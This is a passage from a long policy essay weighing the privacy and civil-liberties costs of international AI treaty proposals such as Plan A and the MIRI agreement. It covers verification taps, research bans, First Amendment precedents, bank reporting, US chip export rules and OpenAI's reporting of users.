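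Both sides can also misuse the facility together. Its computers could run new screening programs without new hardware, which Cankaya counts as an advantage because treaty rules change. Two governments that had agreed to look for fraud could later agree to look for banned political organising. None of the safeguards would stop them, because all are designed to stop one government from deceiving the other. Random sampling would at least prevent a search of everyone's conversations. But in Cankaya's design the inspector issues the challenges, and labels from the operator would make it easier to aim those challenges. Cankaya and Kryś's team already propose that the two sides generate random numbers jointly for the tap, each locking in a number before seeing the other's. A treaty could require the same method for choosing the sample, so that neither government could pick out a person or a company.

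### The objection to Plan A

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A would let governments read nearly all AI use as text, through taps on optical cables. Its author expects businesses to take advice from AI, engineers to design with it and politicians to plan campaigns with it. If so, whoever can read the traffic can read most of what matters in a society. The author compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer, and asks whether such universal oversight has ever been justified.

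The tap design supports the essay's claim about physical access, since the text passes through the tap in readable form and the operator keeps it. The essay's further claim that surveillance would be "technically trivial" is fair for an operator's own government, if the law let it demand the records. It is less fair for a foreign inspector, who would have to defeat the splitters and the sealed facility without being noticed. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for Plan A's verification scheme, follows the same pattern of committing to everything and revealing a small sample, a pattern that comes, according to its documentation, from a technical supplement to the plan. So nothing in the basic scheme requires sending the raw traffic to inspectors.

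Plan A also includes some zero data retention, but the essay considers it very thin. By its account, the plan sets three caps on the computing that may serve users worldwide:

- 100,000 H100-equivalents with zero data retention for consumers
- 100 million with "probabilistic" zero data retention
- 100 billion with none

The essay does not define the middle category, but it presumably means providers would keep a random sample of conversations. A Plan A author who replied to the essay online did not dispute the figures.

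These caps limit how much computing may run under each rule, not how much people actually use. The cap on full protection is a millionth of the cap on unprotected use, but the same ratio would hold for actual use only if every category were full. Epoch AI counts about 20 million leading AI chips, all of which would fit within the first two caps unless the average chip has more than five times the computing power of an H100. Some computing would have to run unprotected only if the world's total grew far beyond today's level, as Plan A expects it to. Until then, the caps would leave room for protection without obliging any provider to offer it.

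In Cankaya's example, 200,000 processors running a small model answer 17 billion requests a day. The smallest cap, 100,000 processors, would therefore allow about 8.5 billion, or roughly one a day for each person on Earth. That would be enough for an occasional private question about a medical symptom or a divorce, but not for people who work with AI all day. A model a hundred times larger could answer only about 85 million requests a day on the same processors. The essay adds that only comparatively weak models could run with full protection. Plan A would also ban new advanced open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so people could not get the same privacy by running a strong new model on their own hardware.

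The essay also objects that nobody would enforce the protection, so Plan A offers only "a hope, which is not a plan." Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop either country from abandoning the deal, but none to make either keep its promise to users. A government could drop zero data retention and leave the rest of the treaty intact.

The Plan A author who replied accepted that the two governments might begin with the plan and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but argued that the other plans under discussion have the same weakness. The author thought most of them would be worse for surveillance, though one, Plan S, might be better. The author also wrote that Plan A "would still work OK" with a much larger share of protected use. If that is right, the plan does not depend on keeping most people's conversations, and it needs some other reason for such low caps. The most likely reason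 is to catch people who misuse AI, which is a different purpose from checking that a rival state is not building superintelligence.

Another commenter asked why China would agree to Plan A rather than a version of it without the privacy protections. Neither the essay nor the replies to it answer this question. It is hard because each government has a strong interest in checking the other's training runs and almost none in whether the other reads its own citizens' conversations. Raising the caps would not change that.

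Some of the verification tools could also help protect privacy if governments wanted to use them that way. Cankaya suggests overwriting a machine's memory with random data to show that no work is hidden on it, and the same procedure could give evidence that a server had kept no conversations. He estimates that this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in storage drives. It would not show whether anyone had copied the data before it reached the server, and neither the essay nor Cankaya's paper describes a plan to use the procedure to check for stored conversations.

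### Which checks need readable text

How much inspectors need to know about people's conversations depends mostly on the rule they are checking. For a limit on the size of training runs, data on machine activity may give them much of what they need. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI system used measurements such as power use and temperature to judge whether a machine was training a model or running one, and roughly how large the model was. Someone determined to cheat might still be able to fool the system.

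A rule that companies may run only approved models is more demanding. The usual check is to rerun the job, which requires a copy of the tenant's request. Nobody has to understand the request, because the computer only needs to confirm that the approved model produces the same reply when given the same words, whatever they are about.

Enforcing a ban on certain uses requires interpreting the text. In Cankaya's design, software inside the sealed facility, possibly another AI model, would do this. He cites a research system in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Such a short answer limits how much private information gets out, but it can still be damaging when the question is whether someone has discussed an abortion or a strike. Deciding what counts as a forbidden use also takes judgement, as Cankaya acknowledges, so false alarms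 would probably be more common than in a simple comparison of outputs.

Treaty drafters could therefore protect privacy more by leaving bans on particular uses of AI out of international inspection than by improving the sealed facility. Countries could still prosecute fraud or weapons offences under their own laws. But they would lose a way to check whether a rival state was itself running the propaganda campaigns or cyberattacks it had promised to stop.

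### How ready the technology is

Much of the tap hardware exists, but the complete system does not. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the cost of building the data centre. Taps on the much faster cables inside would add 0.2% to 1.5%, and would probably still capture only random samples of the traffic. Engineers can tap an optical fibre with a simple splitter that divides the light, but many of the short connections within a rack are copper. Tapping those would require new equipment from the manufacturers and at least a year's preparation.

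Cankaya and Kryś's team have designed their tap but have not yet demonstrated it in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. The gap is less serious than it sounds because the simulation was written in Python, which is slow for this purpose, and other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at full speed. The team expects a demonstration to take a few engineers a few months. Testing against professional attackers would follow.

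Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines taps with rerunning jobs on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The firm has a commercial interest in the field, but it rates progress poorly. It divided the engineering for Plan A's approach into 17 pieces. *Fides* reports that Amodo graded four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. These add up to 18, so one of the counts must be wrong, but most of the pieces are still either not started or not on track.

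Work on securing the computers that rerun jobs is not on track, and neither is work on devices that block hidden signals. Both affect whether users' text would stay inside the sealed facility. Work is active on methods for rerunning a job and comparing the results, so the tools for catching an operator are currently getting more attention than those for protecting its customers.

*Fides* shows that the logic of sampling works in software. In its simulation, a machine slips a forbidden training step into otherwise permitted work. One audit has about a 46% chance of catching it, and ten audits raise the chance above 99.7%. But the testbed uses invented activity records, and software cannot settle the six pieces of work that are entirely physical, such as installing taps and guarding buildings.

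Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed facility. They let an operator prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the request or the model's parameters. The inspector's computers would never handle the tenant's letter, but the operator would still have to keep it until the deadline for challenges had passed.

The proofs take a lot of computing. Cankaya reports that the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The chip could do the original work in under a second. Proving only a sample of requests reduces the computing needed. In his example of 200,000 processors, setting aside 100 of them would produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none revealed a violation, the inspector could be 95% sure that less than 0.028% of requests broke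 the rule. That could still mean nearly five million violations a day. For a model a hundred times larger, he expects each proof to take ten times as much computing, but this assumes that a trend measured on smaller models continues.

The proofs are also hard to apply to AI chips, because they work with whole numbers while the chips use approximate decimals. Matching the chips' results exactly requires an intricate simulation that nobody has yet put inside such a proof. Most current systems also require the company to publish the model's basic structure. A proof that an approved model wrote the reply would not show that the request was lawful. To check that without reading the request, the operator would have to run the screening program inside a proof as well, which would take more computing.

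Other proposals would rely on functions built into the chips to certify what the chips had run. Existing versions require trust in the manufacturer and all its suppliers. Cankaya doubts that China would trust an American chip's record of American activity, or that the United States would trust a Chinese chip's record of Chinese activity, and cites research showing that a saboteur could alter a chip in ways almost impossible to see even under an electron microscope. Amodo recommends combining several methods, including audits, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers can report a hidden training run without anyone storing customers' conversations, but a state that relied on them would need to protect them from their own employers and governments.

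In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe resistance to detailed checks on mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. If governments exempted their armed forces for that reason, the public's conversations could be inspected more closely than the military systems that most worry the other side.

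## Limits on research and open models, and the search for hidden projects

Chip registers and network taps are useful only while building a dangerous system takes a large number of chips. Steady yearly gains in efficiency would weaken any limit on hardware, and Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress from one idea. Inspectors might get little warning of the next such idea. Someone could also succeed with a different approach to AI that needs far less computing.

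The MIRI agreement would therefore restrict research as well as hardware. Inspectors can count chips by visiting buildings, but to learn whether someone is developing a better training method, they need to know what people study, what they publish and who employs them. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope to do little damage outside AI, but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it.

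### What the MIRI agreement would forbid

The draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance", ASI being artificial superintelligence. It lists four kinds:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" its capabilities towards superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed to get there
- methods of training that would let people build superintelligence outside monitored facilities or get round the FLOP thresholds
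- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body would sort this work into two classes. Governments would monitor "Controlled" research and make it available to the division for review, and they would prohibit "Banned" research. The draft gives no test for telling the two classes apart.

The adjectives are vague too. Suppose a doctoral student who works on medical scans finds a way to halve the computing needed to train any model. The draft encourages medical research as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", but her method would work just as well for a chatbot. At the historical rate, with efficiency tripling each year, her improvement equals about seven and a half months of progress. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is dramatic, and the division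 would decide.

Every member state would have a representative in the division, which would answer researchers' questions and could revise the definitions as conditions changed. Scher and colleagues want this flexibility because nobody can list in advance the ideas that will matter. They name brain-inspired AI as one field that officials might add later. The drawback is that researchers could start a lawful project and find it banned a year later.

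The parallel draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further, restricting any new training method that "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Its article on research has no exemption for medicine or other specific applications. The thirty-day emergency power would also let the head of the agency change which research is restricted.

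Under the MIRI agreement, states could not fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or "encourage" banned research. Scher and colleagues wrote the list broadly so that a company could not evade the ban by hiring an engineer in a second country to operate chips in a third. But teaching and publishing are forms of speech. A professor who explained a banned method to a seminar would fall under the same clause as a company that paid for the work. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with publication and funding, since most researchers want to stay within the law.

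The student might also have to report her trick. Each government would set up a secure channel for "inadvertent discoveries" and share the reports with the Research Controls division. Unless the division restricted access to the reports, officials from every member state would see the ideas the procedure was meant to contain.

### How inspectors would check on researchers

Each government would have an agency that got to know the researchers working in "areas adjacent to Restricted Research", told them the rules and punished breaches. Scher and colleagues write that the penalties may need to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest that states could consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

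International checks would come on top of this. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, and the researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. Officials would also track where these people worked. The two countries would place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. The parallel draft provides for monitoring researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs. Neither draft explains whether a scientist could refuse an interview or bring a lawyer.

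Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for tracking people's employment. Several governments established it in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. The centre was gentler than the tracking they cite it to support, because it offered scientists paid projects that they were free to turn down. The paper does recommend similar incentives alongside penalties, because the treaty would put many AI researchers out of work.

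The number of people affected depends on what "adjacent" means. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Roughly a million work for the main chip companies, and millions or tens of millions know at least the technical basics of AI. If checks wrongly cast suspicion on 1% of innocent people, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be 50 of the company staff, 700 of the conference attendees, and 100,000 people in a population of ten million.

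For the chip industry, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring companies instead of individuals, which would be cheaper and would leave most of the million people unmonitored. They are less confident about small groups. A few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue an alternative kind of AI, and intelligence agencies might not notice. Governments that took this possibility seriously would be under constant pressure to watch more people.

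### Whistleblowers, intelligence services and undeclared projects

Whistleblowers could tell inspectors about work that leaves few physical traces. The MIRI agreement would protect anyone who, in good faith, gave credible information about a breach, including employees, suppliers, officials and researchers. It would also protect their relatives and close associates. Governments would have to prevent retaliatory dismissals, blacklisting, lawsuits, visa cancellations and imprisonment, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from reporting. Scher and colleagues add these rules because nuclear treaties lack them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect informants from retaliation by their own governments.

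Whistleblower protection probably restricts liberty less than any other way to check compliance with a research ban. It gives people a right to speak that many employees now sign away, and it relies on information they already have. But Scher and colleagues would also let states pay informants, which gives people a reason to report coworkers on thin evidence.

Under the draft, each state's intelligence services would monitor the others through "national technical means", the arms-control term for satellites, intercepted signals and other remote sensing. States would promise not to interfere with this monitoring or use "deliberate concealment measures" against it. Negotiators developed such language for missiles, but under a treaty that also covers research, intelligence services would be interested in scientists' messages too. The draft does not settle whether a government that protected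 its citizens' encrypted communications would be breaking the promise.

The draft also seems to contradict itself on confidentiality. Reports based on interviews and employment checks would keep "as much sensitive information confidential as possible". But the technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received or produced, unfiltered, to support their own intelligence work. A French researcher's interview answers could therefore reach both countries' intelligence services. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence agencies, which don't pass on shared information without the consent of the agency that supplied it. They note that the rule may apply even to oversight bodies. It would protect secrets well, but a wrongly suspected scientist might never find out what was in the file.

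A search for an undeclared project would combine several kinds of information:

| Source | What it would collect | Whom it would mostly concern |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales records | Buyers, quantities and destinations | Companies and a few private buyers |
| Satellite images and power data | Buildings that use unusual amounts of energy | Owners of large sites |
| Employment records and interviews | Past research, present job and current projects | AI researchers, past and present |
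| Whistleblowers' reports | Allegations and documents | The informant's colleagues and employer |
| Intercepted signals | Communications | Suspects and whoever is in contact with them |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Equipment, and the people and vehicles leaving | Staff and visitors |

Plan A would start with chip sales records, according to Astral Codex Ten. If those account for nearly all the chips, governments would have less need for more personal sources. Sales records would not help enforce a research ban, because a new algorithm doesn't have one.

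### Publishing the research instead

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to research, which it calls total research transparency. Companies at the frontier would have to publish nearly all their algorithms, code and documentation, but would withhold their trained models and much of the training data. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo names this as the plan's second founding principle, after buying time.

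The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, explains how publication would work. Companies would train models only in special research data centres. A public database would record everything that entered or left these sites, including all the activities of AI researchers who used the machines. Anyone could request information from a larger internal database. To stop a model from leaking out gradually, the operators would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, or 86 gigabytes a day. They would auction this capacity, and everyone could then read whatever a bidder requested.

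This would let our doctoral student study the code behind the most advanced models, which no company shows her today, and buy time on the same machines as the company's own researchers, with the same access. In return, she would give up some control over when to publish, because the database would record her experiments on those machines as she ran them, including the failures. If the log named her, it would amount to a public record of her working life. Scientists who used AI to study dangerous pathogens would also have to let the operator log what the AI did for them, and safety researchers could read those logs.

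Compulsory publication would make companies lose their trade secrets. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, supports it in *Total research transparency would be nice* but admits that it would mean "essentially wiping out their ludicrously valuable IP". This support comes from METR's recent experience of questioning four companies about the risk of losing control of AI. METR could not simply ask them to describe their training process in detail, and the companies could redact their answers before METR discussed them with outside experts.

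Séb Krier, whose employer would be among the companies losing secrets, objects that forced publication weakens property rights and removes the incentive to invent. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees about the incentive but calls its loss "a feature, not a bug", because the plan is meant to slow the improvement of algorithms. This answers the economic objection but not the one about property. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the US Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property for which the government may owe compensation if it discloses them, so the companies would probably demand a very large sum.

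The supplement also considers keeping algorithms secret. In the strictest version, researchers and auditors would have to stay inside the data centre and could not communicate with the outside. The supplement estimates very roughly that 14% of new algorithmic knowledge would still leak, compared with 67% under full publication. In a middle version, researchers could come and go while auditors sent out censored reports, and an estimated 47% would leak. The AI Futures Project prefers publication because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

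Plan A would still restrict some research. American and Chinese regulators would jointly ban "egregiously dangerous research directions", but anyone could examine the evidence behind a ban. Scientists could therefore see why their subject had become illegal, which the MIRI agreement does not promise. The two governments would still decide what to ban.

### The ban on new open-weight models

The plan that requires companies to publish their algorithms would also bar them from publishing new trained models after 2030. Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten that the ban on open-weight models is "a genuine cost to freedom", but insists that it has nothing to do with surveillance. People could keep the models they had already downloaded, and nobody would search their computers. New models would stop appearing because the few companies able to train them, most of them Chinese, would no longer do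 so.

Alexander doubts that the ban will do much harm in practice. Training a leading open-weight model already costs more than $100 million, and he wonders whether companies would spend $10 billion on one in 2030 and then give it away. He is right unless better algorithms make it possible to train such a model in a small office, in which case enforcing the ban would mean inspecting much smaller machines.

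Users would lose independence as well as privacy. When a newspaper runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider can change the model or cut off access. Under Plan A, the newspaper could keep doing this only with increasingly outdated models.

The plan offers published algorithms as a substitute. Any company with enough computing power could use them to build a comparable model, and the plan predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. The newspaper would then have more providers to choose from but would still depend on one of them.

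The authors also argue that training code reveals more than a finished model, which is a mass of numbers that nobody can yet interpret. A reader replied that he would rather have the model, because researchers have better tools for finding misbehaviour in a model than in its code. One of the authors then acknowledged that their argument had been somewhat misleading, since most of the training data would stay closed to the public. The risk of misuse gives them a stronger reason for the ban, because stripping the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing than training a new one from published code.

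Alexander is less optimistic than the authors about the substitute. He points out that a government could adopt the ban and drop the duty to publish. One of the authors made that easier to imagine by writing, in the discussion under their reply to Krier, that total research transparency "is NOT a load bearing part of Plan A" and that weaker versions would also fit the plan. The public would then have given up open models and received much less in return. Alexander also expects that a government could order foreign companies to block its citizens from their models, and that the companies would obey.

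### Naam's claim and three American precedents

Ramez Naam writes that Plan A's proposals "violate at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The Fourth Amendment deals with searches and seizures, while the First forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press. The US government has tested several times how far the First Amendment protects dangerous technical knowledge.

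The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covers "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" and data on nuclear fuel, except what officials decide is safe to publish. Such information is "born secret", because the law applies as soon as somebody works it out, even a private citizen who has never seen a government file. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that companies could build nuclear power stations, but kept the category. Scher and colleagues take the Act as a model for restricting AI research, and acknowledge that nobody has settled whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

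The courts came close to settling whether the government can block publication of dangerous technical information in United States v. Progressive (1979). The Progressive, a small political magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer Howard Morland had pieced together largely from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily forbade publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He also thought that wrongly allowing publication would be much more dangerous than wrongly blocking it. About six months later, a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court had ruled. The magazine then published the article.

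Daniel Bernstein did better against the government in the 1990s. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wanted to publish an encryption method together with its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Arms-export rules then classed encryption software as a munition, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A federal district court held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it. In 1999, a panel of appeals judges agreed, two to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to answer to a court. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision in order to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final appeal ruling.

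These cases matter most for the MIRI agreement, which would ban publication directly. A government defending the ban would cite the Progressive judge, since he treated helping others to move faster as a serious enough harm, and Scher and colleagues fear the same harm from better algorithms. But he was ruling on a single article about a weapon whose effects nobody doubted, under an Act with a defined subject. AI research is mostly civilian and has many harmless uses, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. The Bernstein panel's objections also apply to the draft. Officials could redefine the restricted topics, and the articles on research set no deadline for answering a scientist's question and give her no right of appeal. Congress could add a deadline and a right of appeal when it wrote the treaty into American law. A ban on running certain experiments would also be easier to defend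 than a ban on writing about them, because courts protect conduct less than speech.

Naam's claim is weaker against Plan A, at least on publication, because forcing companies to publish gives the public more to read and discuss. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, but courts often let it require companies to disclose facts about their products. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is wary of campaigns against open-source AI, but thezvi quotes him welcoming Plan A's duty to publish.

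The claim is stronger against the plan's bans on research directions and open-weight models. The Bernstein panel stressed that its ruling was narrow and covered source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It left open whether the same protection covers software that only a machine can read. A trained model consists of billions of numbers that nobody reads the way programmers read source code, so a government could argue that releasing one is more like shipping a product than publishing an essay. Researchers who study and modify released models would answer that they learn from them much as programmers learn from code. Naam does not need to win that argument in court, because he refers to the "spirit" of the amendment. A rule that stops people from sharing what they have made restricts expression in the ordinary sense, even if a judge would uphold it.

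In reply, thezvi calls Naam's comparison with twentieth-century authoritarian governments hyperbolic, and argues that any response to superintelligence will sacrifice something people hold sacred. Much of their disagreement is about whether superintelligence is coming at all. Courts would also have to consider that question, because to stop a publication in advance, the US government normally has to prove that it would cause grave and imminent harm. Naam does not think the evidence for such a danger exists.

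## The argument that people are already monitored

Scott Alexander also replies to critics such as Naam that they already live under closer monitoring than Plan A would introduce. He points out in Astral Codex Ten that an American's bank knows whom she pays, and the company behind her chatbot screens what she types and may tell the police. He could have added that intelligence agencies can collect her messages to foreigners without a warrant naming her, under a law called Section 702. A list of the buildings where companies keep AI chips seems a minor intrusion by comparison. Alexander also writes that the Trump administration introduced five chip controls in January 2026, and that he knows of no critic of Plan A who mentioned them.

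The argument is that existing monitoring is more intrusive than a treaty's would be, and that much of the proposed chip regulation is already law. Alexander concludes that people who tolerate the present system but call Plan A a dystopia are inconsistent.

### What American banks report

Alexander writes that his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. He is right that the bank knows who the seller is, at least if he paid by card, but he exaggerates what it reports.

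The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks, casinos, money-transfer firms and some other businesses to keep records and report certain transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Banks must also verify their customers' identities and monitor their accounts for unusual activity. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, a bank must file a report when somebody's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The bank's report gives the person's name, address and taxpayer number, and doesn't imply wrongdoing. Banks must also report suspicious transactions above $5,000, and the law forbids them to tell the customer.

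The price of a sandwich is well below both limits. Sanctions law has no minimum amount, so a payment to somebody in Iran could trigger a report, but a payment to an Iranian who runs a sandwich shop in Chicago would not.

In the year to September 2025, FinCEN received 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports from about 335,000 businesses and other filers, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Including smaller categories, such as reports of foreign bank accounts, it received more than 28 million reports, or about 78,000 a day.

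Alexander is right that banks tell the government far more about individuals than a chip register would, because a bank report names a person, while the register in the MIRI agreement would list clusters of chips and not the people using them. But a treaty might also require operators to keep the traffic passing through their data centres for a later audit. If that traffic included chatbot conversations, operators would hold more intimate records than banks do, even if no inspector ever read them. For example, a conversation may reveal why somebody paid a clinic, as well as the payment that a bank statement would show. The MIRI agreement's checks on scientists would cover far fewer people than bank reporting but would also be more intrusive, since few bank customers have to explain their work to officials or have the government track where they are employed.

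### How bank reporting grew

Congress passed the 1970 Act to deal with large cash deposits of criminal profits. According to FinCEN's *BSA Timeline*, the Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, the campaign against drug trafficking led to another law in 1986, and Congress required suspicious-activity reports in 1992. Congress extended the system again after the September 2001 attacks and updated it in 2020.

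Some of the growth required no new law, because inflation extended the reporting rule to many transactions that would once have been too small in real terms. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it. GAO calculates that the equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880, and that an adjusted threshold would have eliminated at least 90% of the cash reports filed each year since 2014. Instead, the annual number has risen by about 62% since 2002.

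A treaty could expand in the same way. The 16 H100s at the MIRI agreement's registration limit cost about $500,000 in 2025. Alexander writes that the price of a given amount of chip computing falls by 30% a year. If that continued, the same capacity would cost about $84,000 in 2030 and $14,000 in 2035, and a rule aimed at companies would start to cover hobbyists. Prices might fall more slowly under the treaty, because it would restrict work on better chips. But the treaty's drafters expect that they may have to lower their limit, which would cover more people, whereas adjusting the bank reporting threshold for inflation would have exempted more people over time.

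FinCEN has also widened access to the reports. It lets 464 federal, state and local agencies search its database, and since 2005 it has given some agencies complete copies. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that 11 agencies had such copies in 2019 and had opened them to about 35,000 users, while about 14,000 people outside FinCEN were using its own search tool. FinCEN had no record of why it had started giving out copies or how it had reviewed each agency's request, and it had never checked whether the agencies still needed them. Its public notice about how these records are used did not mention the copies. FinCEN accepted the findings and says it now assesses new agreements individually and will reassess each one every five years.

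In 2025, about 61 million of the nearly 64 million searches of the reports took place in agencies' own systems. GAO notes that FinCEN does not track what agencies do there, although the agencies must keep logs.

Governments sometimes cut back monitoring. In January 2024, FinCEN opened a register of the people who own companies, which GAO describes as another source for investigators. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted American companies from it.

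It is unclear how much investigators gain from these reports. Between 2014 and 2023, financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search tool. The low share may reassure people who worry about officials reading their records, but it also suggests that the government did not need to collect most of the reports.

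*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that Congress should end the bank reporting system and require investigators to get warrants. Its figure of 275 is too low, because it covers only the tax authority's criminal investigators and appears to leave out cases that began with anything other than a suspicious-activity report. On Anthony's own assumptions, the total for all bank reports would be about 308.

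The rest of his argument doesn't depend on that figure. FinCEN says that 11.7% of the tax investigators' new cases in 2025 began with a bank report, but that the main suspect appeared in at least one report in 88.6% of all the new cases. So in most of these cases, the reports helped investigators who already had another reason to look and might have been able to persuade a judge to issue a warrant. A defender of the system could answer that a warrant is of little use until investigators know which bank to serve it on.

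### The chip rule of January 2026

The five chip controls come from *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export licensing agency. The rule covers US exports to China and Macau of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The bureau will consider a licence only if the exporter meets a list of conditions, which only partly match Alexander's list.

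| Control, as Alexander describes it | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers carry out bank-style identity checks on their customers | The exporter confirms that the sale involves no military or otherwise prohibited buyer or user |
| Chipmakers prove that their customers check their own customers | The exporter submits a description of how the recipient screens people who use the chips remotely |
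| Customers promise not to disclose models trained on the chips without informing the government | If the recipient rents out computing, the exporter verifies that it will not transfer such models to undisclosed users or without permission |
| Chipmakers certify the physical security of their customers' customers | The exporter describes the physical security of the final recipient |
| A third-party laboratory tests all the chips | An independent American laboratory checks every shipment, but may test a sample |

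Alexander gets the conditions roughly right, though he makes several sound stricter than they are. He is more misleading about whom they affect. He mentions later that they were part of an effort to sell chips to China, but his list reads as if they applied to every sale. A Texas company buying the same chips for a data centre in Texas doesn't have to meet any of them. For exporters, the rule was a relaxation, because officials had previously reviewed such licence applications with a presumption of refusal. The bureau expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year and estimated that the extra paperwork would take 28 hours in total.

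The rule does include one intrusive condition that Alexander leaves out. Exporters must give the bureau a list of intended remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. This requirement goes further than the MIRI agreement's chip register.

Alexander calls these regulations "a substantial fraction of the way to Plan A's", which seems generous. The rule omits the parts of Plan A that most worry its critics. It creates no register of chips inside the United States, lets no foreign inspector into an American building and gives nobody a way to halt chips remotely. The comparison may also be out of date, since Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology in November.

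Alexander says he doesn't remember hearing about the rule at the time, and he treats the lack of protest as a sign that such controls are tolerable. A simpler explanation is that few people outside the industry had reason to notice. Export-control law let the bureau issue the rule without inviting public comment, and it took effect the day the government published it. Someone who fears that governments extend monitoring without public debate could cite this rule as an example.

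### What OpenAI saw before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound. OpenAI had closed the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026).

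O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025, and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a report, so the company closed the account and told nobody. Edelson, a law firm that is pressing OpenAI for answers, says in its statement *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that roughly a dozen employees looked at the case and some wanted to contact the police. The firm also quotes OpenAI's explanation that frequent reports could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

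OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for reporting users by the time of the letter. It may now report a user who has not mentioned a target, a method or a time, and O'Leary writes that OpenAI would have reported the account under these criteria. OpenAI also promised Canada direct contacts for its police and better detection of banned users who come back. The killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public.

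Alexander says companies already monitor all chatbot conversations and report users who "say anything wrong". His claim about monitoring is fair, because OpenAI automatically screens for signs of violence among hundreds of millions of users. But in the case he cites, OpenAI did not tell the police anything until after the killings. OpenAI now needs less evidence to report a user, so his description has since become more accurate.

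OpenAI's letter gives no figure for how many users it has reported. FinCEN publishes such totals for banks every year, so the public knows less about OpenAI's reporting than about the government's financial database. Even if a company with 500 million users wrongly reported only one in a million, police would visit 500 innocent people.

Alexander says that only adopting Plan A would end this monitoring, because the plan calls for zero data retention in consumer AI. That overstates what the plan offers, since its cap on fully protected use is so low. Software could still screen a conversation as it arrived, even if the conversation were deleted afterwards. A legislature could also restrict screening and storage without a treaty.

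### Who can look, and on what terms

Bank reports, chatbot logs and chip records differ in who holds the information and in what officials must do to see it.

| Information | Who holds it | When officials can see it |
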